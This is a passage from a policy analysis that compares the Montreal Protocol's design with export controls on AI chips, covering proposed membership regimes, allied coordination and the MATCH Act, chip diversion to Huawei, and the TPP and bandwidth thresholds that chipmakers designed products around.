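This is a reasonable argument, but it depends on the leader using the extra time for safety. The chip rules don't require American companies to do that. They can instead use the extra chips to go faster, and the growth figures suggest that the industry as a whole has done so. A lead also reassures only the country that has it. Chinese developers who are behind have more reason to hurry and less to spare for testing.

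The other argument concerns misuse. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, compares AI chips to the materials for nuclear weapons and argues that governments should track them and keep them from terrorists and other rogue actors. Denial fits this purpose much better, because a terrorist group can't build its own chip industry in response and nobody needs to offer it a way to join. The United States and China might enforce such a ban together, since both would suffer from an attack. For rival great powers, the paper relies mainly on deterrence, meaning that a country making a bid for AI dominance would expect others to sabotage its projects. Its case for denying chips is therefore stronger for rogue actors than for China's large technology companies.

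### Turning exclusion into membership

Several proposals would open access to chips to any country that accepts certain rules, as the Protocol did with trade. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets its members export nuclear material only under international safeguards. An International AI Agency would set safety and security standards for the largest training runs and check whether countries met them. Only countries that met the standards could buy the most advanced chips in quantity, but members could reconsider if a country later complied. Belfield points out that this would give China a path to chips that the present controls do not.

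The plan has some practical advantages. Only a handful of governments would have to take part at first, because the essential companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Chips also go out of date within a few years, so a country could not stockpile them and then leave. The penalty for breaking the rules would still matter after a country joined, giving it a reason to comply as well as to join.

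Belfield acknowledges three objections. The agreement would encourage smuggling and domestic chip industries, though the existing controls already do. It would divide the world into countries that are allowed to have a powerful technology and countries that are not, and big importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates could resent having to qualify. China could also see it as a hostile act.

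Belfield expects the agency to begin as a group of American allies, without China, because of the general hostility between the United States and China, Chinese anger at the export controls and Western fears of espionage. China would then face standards that it had no part in writing, so by Barrett's test, a threat to withhold chips would lack the legitimacy that the Protocol's ban had.

Barrett's model suggests that timing is another difficulty. A country joins only if the trade it would lose by staying out is worth more to it than the freedom it would give up by joining. Imported chips are worth most to China while its own are scarce and slow. Every year of unconditional denial pushes China to improve its own chips, so the longer American officials wait to offer membership in a conditional regime, the less that offer will be worth to China.

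*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes a system closer to the Protocol's design. An international body would certify whole countries, rather than individual companies, by checking whether their AI regulation met agreed standards. Participating countries would refuse to import goods involving AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell them specialised chips. This resembles Article 4, which limits trade in both directions. A country that doesn't need foreign chips would still have a reason to join if it needs foreign customers.

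The import ban would face a problem that the ozone negotiators also faced. A customs officer can find CFCs in a refrigerator, but experts thought it impracticable to identify goods that were made with CFCs but no longer contained any. Most uses of AI are similarly hard to detect, because an inspector looking at a drug, a machine part or a piece of software usually can't tell whether an AI system from an uncertified country helped design it. A narrower ban on selling access to AI models would be easier to enforce but would threaten less trade.

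Both plans regulate how members develop AI but let them buy as many chips as they like. A limit on quantity, like the Protocol's, would cap chip production. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) include production quotas in a plan for a "Compute Pause Button", which would stop any training run above an agreed amount of computation. They would combine the quotas with export controls, chip tracking and limits built into the hardware. They do not assume that governments are ready to do this, and they warn that the threshold would need regular revision because better algorithms get more out of the same computation.

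Quotas would also act slowly. If the world's computing power grows 2.6-fold in a year, chips added that year make up about 62% of the year-end total. If governments then froze production at that level, the total would still grow by about 62% the next year and 38% the year after, ignoring chips that wear out. The Protocol's drafters had a similar problem with the CFCs already in refrigerators and foams. To hold total computing power steady, governments would have to cut production deeply at once or restrict the use of chips that companies already own. American companies would bear most of the cost, which may explain why no government has proposed either step.

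### Restraint on American developers

Export control law has restrained an American developer at least once. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used it to make Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. An executive order that month had called for a voluntary framework for showing new models to the government before release and disclaimed any licensing requirement. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), an article in the law and national security publication Lawfare, argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

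The Anthropic order shows that the government can also quickly apply the authority behind its chip controls to a leading American company. But the order differed greatly from the ozone treaty's limits. It lasted 19 days, it covered finished models rather than the computing power used to make them, and no other country took on a matching obligation.

Some of the people such a limit would bind have begun to ask for one. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposes a general pause but would let the government block risky training and would have companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model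 to help build the next. Later in November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise them only after showing adequate safeguards.

American CFC makers made a similar change in the 1980s, when they began to support international rules. If Congress or the companies limited American AI development, leakage would become a real concern, since work that stopped in California could continue in China. Export controls would then serve much the same purpose as Article 4, protecting a limit that the United States had accepted for itself. They would still need a provision like the Protocol's, which let non-members trade freely once they had shown that they kept to the same limits.

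## Are there few enough producers, and will their governments stay together?

A limit on supply depends on the governments that control it. In 1987 CFC production was concentrated enough for a few governments to decide its future, and the most difficult steps in making AI chips are even more concentrated. The two cases differ more in the companies' interests than in the number of producers. American CFC makers came to want an international treaty, but Nvidia and ASML lose Chinese sales under the chip controls.

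### How concentrated the two industries are

In the mid-1980s, fewer than two dozen companies made most of the world's CFCs. DuPont made about a quarter, and factories in the United States and the European Community together made roughly three-quarters. Because production was so concentrated, eleven ratifications could be enough to bring the Protocol into force.

The table compares CFCs with four products in the AI chip supply chain. The chip figures are rough estimates from 2025 and early 2026.

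| Product | Leading supplier and its share | Other main suppliers | Governments with direct authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs in 1986 | DuPont, about 25% | About 20 chemical companies | United States, European Community members, Japan, Soviet Union |
| AI accelerators | Nvidia, about 60% of computing power in use | Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei | United States, China |
| Manufacture of the most advanced chips | TSMC, about 90% | Samsung, Intel | Taiwan, South Korea, United States |
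| EUV lithography machines | ASML, 100% | None | Netherlands |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, more than half | Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |

Some of these shares depend on the measure. Nvidia's share is higher by revenue, often estimated at 80% or more, because Google and Amazon mostly use their own chips instead of selling them. TSMC's share of all contract chipmaking is closer to 70%, since many companies can make older kinds of chips.

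CFC makers competed to sell the same product, so if one government closed its country's factories, foreign ones could take the orders. The main chip companies mostly work at different steps of production, so one government can do a great deal alone. For example, if the Netherlands refuses to license exports of EUV machines, no other country can supply them.

At other steps, suppliers compete. American companies such as Applied Materials and Lam Research make machines that deposit and etch the layers of a chip, but so does Tokyo Electron of Japan. If the United States alone restricts these machines, a Chinese factory can buy many similar ones from Japan. Most of the allies' disputes concern tools like these and older lithography machines that American law does not clearly cover.

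### Why each step is hard to enter

CFCs were easy to make. A manufacturer could produce CFC-11 by reacting carbon tetrachloride with hydrogen fluoride over a catalyst, a process chemists had known for decades. India and China built their own plants. The industry was concentrated because a few companies had developed the market early, and the treaty's trade ban had to discourage new producers.

Chips are much harder. Sastry and colleagues describe the supply chain as highly inelastic, meaning that output responds slowly even when buyers offer more money. The obstacles vary from step to step:

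- Designing accelerators takes skilled engineers, but Nvidia's greater advantage is its software. Programmers have written for its CUDA system since 2007, and moving their work to another chip costs time. Google and Amazon have shown that a rich company can design its own, which makes this the easiest of the four steps to enter.
- An advanced factory costs $20 billion or more. Its owner then has to raise the yield, the proportion of chips that work, by finding and correcting thousands of small faults. TSMC learns faster than its rivals because it makes more chips, and customers prefer the foundry with the best yield.
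- An EUV machine fires a laser at about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second to produce light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Air and glass absorb this light, so it has to travel through a vacuum and bounce off mirrors. Each mirror reflects about 70% of it, and ten reflections leave less than 3%. ASML and its suppliers spent decades making a light source strong enough, and mirrors smooth enough, for a factory.
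- Makers of high-bandwidth memory stack thin memory chips and join them with thousands of vertical connections. Small faults multiply. If each of twelve layers has a 99% chance of surviving the process, 89% of the stacks work, but at 95% a layer only 54% do.

AI chips have fewer suppliers than CFCs did, and those suppliers are harder to replace. But the Montreal Protocol covered nearly all the producing countries, including those that would otherwise have expanded production. China is the main target of the chip controls, and it also has more money and reason to become a new producer than any other country.

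### Why American chemical companies wanted a treaty

The American chemical industry did not at first favour international rules. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, while European companies kept selling them for that use. By 1986 American producers expected Congress or the courts to force further cuts. DeSombre notes that their trade group, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, still said that year that fully satisfactory substitutes would not be available in the foreseeable future. Its members backed a treaty anyway, so that their foreign competitors would face the same limits.

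DuPont also had something to gain from replacing CFCs. They were an old product that many companies could make, and they made up only about 2% of DuPont's sales. The substitutes were harder to make, their production processes could be patented, and they sold for several times the price. If a customer replaced a tonne of CFCs with half a tonne of a substitute at five times the price per tonne, the supplier's revenue from that customer would be two and a half times as high, though the substitute would also cost more to produce.

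Customers would pay that much only if CFCs were unavailable or heavily taxed, so the substitute's maker needed regulation. It needed regulation in many countries because worldwide sales would recover more of the research cost than American sales alone. DeSombre quotes Alan Miller as saying that companies with the best alternatives expected to "capture a multi-billion dollar world market". In 1988, a year after governments signed the Protocol, DuPont and AT&T announced competitively priced CFC substitutes for use in electronics, food packaging and other applications.

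### What Nvidia and ASML stand to lose

Nvidia is in nearly the opposite position. AI chips bring in most of its revenue, and it has no replacement to sell Chinese customers once the US government bars the chips they want. It has designed weaker versions to comply with the rules, but Washington has restricted some of those as well. Customers who cannot get Nvidia's chips may turn to Huawei, whereas DuPont could sell its own substitute to customers who gave up its CFCs.

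*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia has stopped selling its licensed H200 chips to China and has told investors not to expect revenue there. Nvidia still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China in its latest quarter. As long as chips are scarce, it can sell other customers much of what China doesn't get. Its more lasting concern is that Chinese programmers will learn to use a competitor's chips and software.

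In 2025 Nvidia, with White House backing, lobbied to remove the Gain AI Act from the annual defence bill. The act would have made chipmakers serve American buyers before Chinese ones. At a Senate hearing in December 2026, Senator Jim Banks told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the company had spent $5 million fighting it, and challenged him for now appearing to support such a law. If Nvidia has changed its position, it did so under heavy political pressure, during a controversy over the smuggling of its chips. DuPont also faced pressure, but it could expect to earn money from the rules on CFCs.

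The American makers of chipmaking tools are a closer match for the chemical companies of 1986. They already face strict rules at home, and foreign competitors sell to the customers they have lost. The *MATCH Act Primer* (2026) from the Vandenberg Coalition, an advocacy group that supports tighter controls, objects that Dutch and Japanese companies do not face the same restrictions as American ones. Unlike DuPont, though, the American toolmakers have no new product to sell to the customers they give up. Applying the same rules to their foreign competitors would only stop those competitors from taking the business.

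ASML would only lose from matching rules. China provided nearly a third of its revenue in 2025 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*), and Faisal reports that the company expects about 20% in 2026. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China. Its business there is largely in deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the previous generation, which use longer-wavelength light. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that Chinese manufacturers bought more than $13 billion worth of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, and that more than 300 are now thought to be running in Chinese factories.

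ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that limiting sales would push Chinese companies to build their own tools faster. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, replies that China will use ASML's machines to build its own industry and eventually drive ASML out of the market. Both expect Chinese competition but disagree about whether selling machines delays or hastens it. ASML has a financial interest in its argument, which could still be correct.

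### A coalition without a treaty

Countries that want to coordinate export controls would normally use the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states founded in 1996. Its members keep a common list of arms and of civilian goods with military uses. Adding to the list requires consensus, so Russia, as a member, can block additions. Each government also decides whether to license exports of a listed good, so two members may treat the same buyer differently. Taiwan is not a member. The Arrangement therefore suits slow changes that no member strongly opposes, and the United States has instead negotiated chip controls with a few governments at a time.

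IO+ reports that in 2019, three years before the American rules of October 2022, heavy American pressure led the Dutch government to stop ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China at the last minute. Chinese chipmakers then turned to older DUV machines, which they could still buy. By exposing each wafer several times, they have made advanced chips with these machines, though at higher cost and with lower yields.

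Japan began to require licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands began to require them for its more advanced DUV machines that September. Neither government named China in its rules. Both preferred to present the controls as their own security policy and to keep control of the decisions. When the United States widened its controls on foreign-made tools in December 2024, it exempted equipment shipped from the Netherlands and Japan in return for controls it regarded as similar.

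South Korea and Taiwan take part in other ways. SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, but they need American permission to bring restricted tools into their large memory factories in China. South Korea has not adopted chip controls like the Dutch or Japanese ones, and the United States restricts Korean high-bandwidth memory mainly through its foreign direct product rule. Taiwan relies heavily on TSMC's compliance with American law, though in June 2025 it began requiring permits for exports to Huawei and to SMIC, China's largest foundry.

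This coalition has held for more than three years on the most important item, EUV machines, which no country has sold to China. It has been looser on older equipment. Unlike the Protocol's members, the governments have no common secretariat to monitor one another and no voting procedure. They also have no agreed list of Chinese factories to avoid.

Fairness is another source of strain. According to IO+, Dutch critics complain that American companies keep getting exemptions despite Washington's security arguments, such as one that let Nvidia keep selling some advanced chips to China in exchange for giving the US government a quarter of the proceeds. This makes it hard for Washington to ask the Netherlands to give up machine sales on security grounds. In the ozone negotiations, the United States could point to cuts it had already made at home.

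### The MATCH Act

In April 2026, members of Congress from both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act to close the gaps between American and allied rules. The original version would have banned exports of DUV machines to all of China, named five Chinese chip companies for special restrictions and given allies 150 days to adopt equivalent controls, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*.

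The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 22 April. The revised text before it, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), sets out how the process would work:

1. American officials would identify the "key chokepoint" tools that China cannot make in volume at comparable quality, and the Chinese factories making advanced chips.
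2. They would ask each allied country that makes such tools to restrict them across China. The allies would also have to refuse most other equipment for the listed factories and require licences for servicing it.
3. After 240 days, which the government could extend once by up to 60, officials would have to certify that every such ally had complied or name those that had not.
4. For the named countries, the Commerce Department would apply American controls directly. It could do this even if a machine contained only a trace of controlled American parts, or it could restrict the supply of essential parts.
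5. If an ally later adopted equivalent controls, officials could lift the American ones. They would have to restore them if the ally weakened its rules.

This resembles the ozone treaty's trade provisions more than anything the controls offer China. An ally faces a penalty if it stays out, and it can end the penalty by adopting the same rules. The threat is believable because ASML's machines contain American components, including light sources made in San Diego. But carrying it out would give ASML and Tokyo Electron a reason to design American parts out of their machines, which would gradually weaken Washington's leverage over them. Unlike the Protocol, which has no end date, the House text would expire after five years.

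The allies object mainly to how the rules would be made. A Dutch foreign ministry spokesperson called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners", and the Dutch government wants each country to set its own export rules. Maroš Šefčovič, the European trade commissioner, said allies should agree on restrictions through consultation, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). Barrett thought the ozone treaty's trade ban was legitimate because every party had a voice in making it, whereas the Dutch and Japanese would have 150 or 240 days to adopt a policy that Congress had written.

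Servicing has caused almost as much argument as new sales. DUV machines need regular maintenance, software updates and spare parts, so a servicing ban would affect equipment that Chinese factories bought legally years ago. Supporters see this as a rare chance to reduce China's existing capacity, while critics warn that Chinese engineers might respond by dismantling and copying the machines. ASML earns an estimated $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year from servicing, and up to $9 billion of its sales to China could be at risk if the bill also stopped deliveries. Faisal reports that negotiators have since softened the servicing rule, so that companies would need American permission instead of facing an outright ban.

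The bill was close to passing at the start of December 2026. House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill with two other measures on AI chips, and Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave his approval on 3 December. Faisal says this version gives the allies 150 days, so if it became law at the end of the year, they would have until about the end of May 2027. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, then said that the proposal was too broad and might slip into 2027 if Congress could not amend it in time. The Dutch trade minister planned to go to Washington to argue against it.

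### How chips made by TSMC reached Huawei

Even a determined government can lose control of a chip if the factory doesn't know who the real customer is. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020 because of American rules. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart one of Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processors and found a die, the piece of silicon that carries a chip's circuits, made by TSMC.

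The dies apparently reached Huawei through Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that had ordered them from TSMC under its own name. TSMC stopped shipments to Sophgo and informed the American and Taiwanese governments. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei, but the Commerce Department added it to the Entity List in January 2025. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported an estimate of more than two million dies, enough for about a million of Huawei's later Ascend 910C processors, which use two each.

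The industry's concentration explains the size of the leak. When one foundry makes nearly all the advanced chips, a government has to monitor only one company's orders, but a single mistake there can give a rival enough chips for a year or more. A small CFC plant that broke the rules in 1990 could not have done as much damage.

A foundry also has difficulty judging an order, because it receives a circuit design and may never see the finished product. A dishonest customer can describe an AI processor as something else. The Commerce Department responded in January 2025 with the foundry due diligence rule, under which a foundry must presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip for data centres unless it can show otherwise. The specialist companies that package and test chips must presume the same.

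The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) lists three ways to overcome the presumption: relying on a designer that the bureau has approved, a designer that counts as authorised under the rule's criteria, or an approved packaging company. For some orders from other designers, the foundry or packager can also use the number of transistors, the tiny switches that do a chip's calculations. A chip with fewer than about 30 billion transistors is unlikely to be a powerful AI processor. A packager can estimate the number from the die's size and manufacturing process, so it doesn't have to rely on the designer's figure.

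This leaves the bureau with many companies to vet. In April 2026 it extended the deadline for designers' applications by about eight months, to 31 December, partly to give itself more time to process them. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule restricts how foundries and packagers can clear chips from designers that are neither approved nor authorised, and the options now depend on where the designer or its ultimate parent company is based. A designer in Singapore with a Chinese parent may therefore face stricter treatment, but the foundry still has to find out who the parent is.

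## How are ozone-depleting chemicals and AI chips measured for control?

A law that restricts chemicals or chips has to specify which ones it covers and, if it limits the total amount, how to add them up. The Montreal Protocol gives each chemical a weight based on the ozone it destroys, and limits each country's weighted total. The American rules give each chip a score based on its peak speed, and mainly use the score to decide whether exporting that chip requires a licence.

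### Weighing chemicals by the ozone they destroy

Ozone depletion potential (ODP) is the ozone that a kilogram of a chemical destroys, relative to a kilogram of CFC-11. The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) lists a value for every ozone-depleting chemical it controls, including these four:

| Chemical | Typical use | ODP | Tonnes that do as much harm as one tonne of CFC-11 |
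|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-11 | Insulating foam | 1.0 | 1 |
| CFC-113 | Cleaning electronics | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| Halon-1301 | Fire-fighting systems | 10.0 | 0.1 |
| HCFC-22 | Air conditioning | 0.055 | About 18 |

The differences come from chemistry. Halon-1301 contains bromine, which destroys ozone much more efficiently than chlorine does. HCFC-22 contains hydrogen, so it reacts with other gases near the ground and most of it breaks down before reaching the stratosphere.

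A small difference between molecules can determine whether the treaty controls a chemical. Robert Reinstein, an American negotiator, gave an example in an oral history published by the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training. In 1990 the parties were about to add a solvent called 1,1,1-trichloroethane, and someone suggested also covering 1,1,2-trichloroethane, which has the same atoms in a different arrangement. Reinstein asked the industry advisers, who told him that the second solvent did not affect the ozone layer. The treaty gives the first an ODP of 0.1 and does not cover the second.

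The treaty describes its ozone-depletion potentials (ODPs) as estimates, and the parties can revise them by the same vote they use to tighten limits. Where scientists could give only a range, as for many HCFCs, countries have to use the highest value. Later research has put the ODP of halon-1301 well above 10, the figure the treaty still uses. The outdated figure distorts a country's accounts little, because the country applies the same weight to its baseline and its later use.

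### Adding up a country's use

Under Article 3 of the treaty, a country multiplies the tonnes of each chemical by its ODP and adds up the results within each group of similar chemicals. It does this separately for production, imports and exports, then calculates its consumption as production plus imports minus exports. Production excludes recycled chemicals, feedstocks and chemicals that the country destroys by an approved method. Chemicals inside a finished product don't count either, so a country that imports refrigerators does not add the CFCs in them to its total.

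Suppose a country made 8,000 tonnes of CFC-11 in 1986, exported 2,000 tonnes of it and imported 5,000 tonnes of CFC-113. Its consumption was (8,000 − 2,000) × 1.0 + 5,000 × 0.8, or 10,000 weighted tonnes. The treaty's original terms would have required the country to halve this to 5,000 by 1998, and it could have done so in several ways:

| | Tonnes of CFC-11 used | Tonnes of CFC-113 used | Weighted total |
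|---|---|---|---|
| In 1986 | 6,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Spare the electronics factories | 1,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Spare the foam makers | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Halve both | 3,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 |

All three plans do the same harm to the ozone layer by the treaty's weights, so diplomats did not need to choose between them. The government could first cut whichever use its industries found easiest to give up.

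This freedom applies only within a group. CFCs and halons are in different groups, each with its own limits. If they had shared a limit, the country could have given up 500 tonnes of halon-1301 and kept all its CFCs.

The parties used the same method for HFCs in 2016 but changed the weights. Countries multiply the tonnes of each gas by its global warming potential, which measures the gas's effect on the climate relative to carbon dioxide. A tonne of HFC-134a counts as 1,430 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and a tonne of HFC-32 as 675.

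### Why the treaty limits production and consumption

The European Community wanted the treaty to limit only production. According to Reinstein, who negotiated this part of the treaty for the United States, Europe exported about 40% of its output. If the treaty had cut production by 40%, European companies could have stopped exporting and still supplied all their customers at home. Countries that relied on European CFCs would have borne the whole cut.

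The United States proposed limiting consumption instead, and by Reinstein's account most other countries agreed. The talks stalled until he and a friend at the European Commission decided over dinner that the treaty would have to limit both production and consumption. Their instructions prevented them from proposing this, so they asked a Swedish negotiator to do it. The US Environmental Protection Agency objected, and Reinstein pushed the compromise through anyway. This is his own recollection and it flatters him, but the treaty does contain both limits.

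The country in the example would therefore also have had to halve its production, to 4,000 tonnes, apart from a small allowance for supplying developing countries. To keep using 5,000 tonnes of CFC-11, it would have had to import at least 1,000 tonnes. Countries could also transfer production allowances to each other if their combined output stayed within their combined limit. Reinstein explains that chemical plants don't run well below about 70% of capacity, so it made sense to close some and run others near full capacity.

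The January 2026 conditions for selling chips to China put American customers first. Like the European proposal, they protect supply in the producer's own market and leave any shortage to foreign buyers.

### Scoring a chip

The American measure is total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security adopted it in October 2023, after companies complained that there were several ways to calculate the previous measure. The formula is:

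TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. In each step, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. Manufacturers count each step as two operations, so the formula multiplies MacTOPS by two. The bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers the chip multiplies. Longer numbers are more precise but take more work to multiply.

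Anyone can calculate a chip's TPP by multiplying the speed on the manufacturer's datasheet by the bit length. Nvidia's H100 can perform 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. It is half as fast with 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is the same. If a chip's TPP differs between bit lengths, the highest value counts. Nvidia also advertises a speed of 3,958 trillion operations a second for the H100, but the formula excludes this figure because it assumes that many of the numbers are zero and the chip can skip them.

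The same calculation gives the following scores, using the companies' published speeds:

| Chip | Trillions of operations a second | Bit length | TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes a second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 312 | 16 | 4,992 | About 2,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 8 | 2,368 | 4,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 752 | 16 | 12,032 | 3,200 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 | 3,350 |
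| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 | 4,800 |
| AMD MI325X | 2,615 | 8 | 20,920 | 6,000 |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 4,500 | 8 | 36,000 | 8,000 |

A limit on TPP alone would be easy to avoid by making chips smaller. If a designer divided the H100 into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of 3,958, below the limit of 4,800, and a buyer could connect the four to get nearly the same computing power. The bureau therefore added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of silicon in square millimetres. The H100 has about 814 square millimetres of silicon and a density of about 19, and each of the four smaller chips would have the same density. Only silicon made with modern, non-planar transistors counts towards the area, so a designer can't lower the density by attaching a large piece of silicon with older, planar transistors.

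The 2023 rule sets two levels of control for data-centre chips. A chip belongs to a level if it meets either of the conditions listed for that level.

| Level | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Upper | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| Lower | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

The upper-level thresholds are just below the A100's TPP of 4,992 and density of about 6.0. Sellers could ship lower-level chips to China without a licence if they notified the bureau and it did not object within 25 days.

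### Chips designed to fit the limits

The original rule, from October 2022, covered a chip only if it scored at least 4,800 on an earlier version of TPP and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The A100 barely met both thresholds. Nvidia then lowered the A100's link speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the result in China as the A800. It made the H800 the same way, by cutting the H100's link speed from 900 to 400, and both new chips could calculate as fast as the originals.

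Link speed matters because chips that train a model together must constantly share results. But engineers can hide much of the delay by having the chips calculate while data is moving between them. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this when it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. By October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security had concluded that some chips it did not control were nearly as good for training as those it did. It replaced the link-speed test with measures of TPP and performance density, and both the A800 and the H800 then needed licences.

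Nvidia's next chip for China was the H20. Its TPP of 2,368 is below the threshold of 2,400. Nvidia based it on the H100's large piece of silicon but disabled much of its arithmetic capacity, so its density is about 2.9, below the other threshold of 3.2. The H20 therefore avoided both levels of control. Link speed no longer counted, so Nvidia could give it the H100's full 900 gigabytes a second.

The limits also covered Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres are exempt if they score below 4,800, but the RTX 4090 scored about 5,300. Nvidia made a version for China, the RTX 4090D, with about 11% fewer processing cores, which brought it just under the limit.

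Any threshold for individual products encourages this kind of design. Chips that score 4,799 and 4,801 are almost equally useful, but only the first can be sold freely, so sellers gain a great deal by staying just under the limit. ODP gives chemical companies a better incentive because there is no cutoff below which a chemical stops counting. If a company replaces a chemical with one that has half the ODP, each tonne of the replacement uses half as much of a country's allowance and does half the harm.

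### Why memory bandwidth became a limit

The H20 has 15% of the H100's TPP, but it can read data from its memory faster. This speed, called memory bandwidth, matters most when a finished model is answering users. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters, the numbers learned in training, from memory.

To run a model with 70 billion parameters, each stored in one byte, a chip has to read 70 gigabytes for every token. An H20 reads 4,000 gigabytes a second, so it can produce at most 57 tokens a second, compared with 48 for an H100. Each token takes about two operations per parameter, so producing 57 tokens a second takes about 8 trillion operations a second, less than 3% of what the H20 can do. The H20 is therefore faster for a single user, despite its much lower TPP. The H100 regains its advantage when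 it serves many users together, because it can read each parameter once and use it for all of them.

Peak speed can be misleading for other processors too. The Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *Measuring NPU Performance* explains that neural processing units, smaller AI processors of the kind found in phones, spend part of their time idle, waiting for data from memory. A processor that is busy 90% of the time can do as much work as two similar ones that are each busy 45% of the time.

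In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip that matched its memory or link bandwidth. The January 2026 rule made memory bandwidth a formal limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security now reviews applications to sell a chip to China case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is well below both limits. AMD's MI325X also qualifies, but its TPP is only 80 points below the limit. The B200 exceeds both limits.

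The bureau did not explain why it limited bandwidth, but it may have wanted to prevent another chip like the H20, which was much better at running models than its TPP score indicated. With a limit on TPP alone, Nvidia could have made such a chip by combining Blackwell's faster memory with a weaker processor. The bandwidth limit covers memory mounted beside the processor and memory placed elsewhere, so moving the memory does not avoid it.

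The bureau also restricted the new policy to chips already on sale in the United States when it published the rule, so a company gains nothing by designing a new chip to fit just below these limits. Applicants must report the chip's link speed and memory capacity, although the rule sets no maximum for either. An independent American laboratory must also test samples from each shipment.

### The threshold for data centres

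TPP can also measure a whole data centre, by adding the scores of its chips. The remote-access rule of November 2026 does this, and sets its threshold for data centres that serve Chinese companies at 12 million TPP. The law firm Wiley gives this figure in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Dividing 12 million by the score of each chip shows how many it takes to cross the threshold:

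| Chip | Number needed to exceed 12 million TPP |
|---|---|
| A100 | 2,404 |
| H100 or H200 | 758 |
| MI325X | 574 |
| B200 | 334 |

The 334 B200s would fit in five of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. The 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek used to train V3 had a combined score of about 32 million, well above the 12 million threshold. 5,068 H20s would also reach the threshold, but the licence requirement covers only chips in the main control categories, and Nvidia designed the H20 to fall outside them.

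Adding up total processing performance (TPP) limits computing power better than counting chips. If the limit were 758 chips of any kind, a data centre could more than double its computing power by replacing its H100s with B200s, while staying within the limit.

Morrison Foerster notes that the count also covers linked data centres, which share work over a network. An operator therefore cannot lower the count by dividing one large cluster between several buildings. But the rule does not add up what a Chinese company rents from separate operators, so it does not limit the company's total.

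### How the two measures age

A tonne of CFC-11 released today destroys about as much ozone as a tonne released in 1986, although better refrigerators may need less of it. Scientists have revised their estimates of ozone-depletion potential (ODP) because they understand the atmosphere better, but the property itself has stayed nearly the same.

The usefulness of a given amount of TPP keeps changing, partly because of how the formula treats precision. It multiplies speed by bit length, so a chip that works twice as fast on numbers half as long gets the same score. That was sensible when developers needed long numbers for accurate results, but they have since learned to use 8-bit and even 4-bit numbers for much of their work. A developer who moves from 16 bits to 8 on an H100 can do twice as many operations a second, but the chip's TPP is still 15,832. Better algorithms also let developers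 do more with the same TPP.

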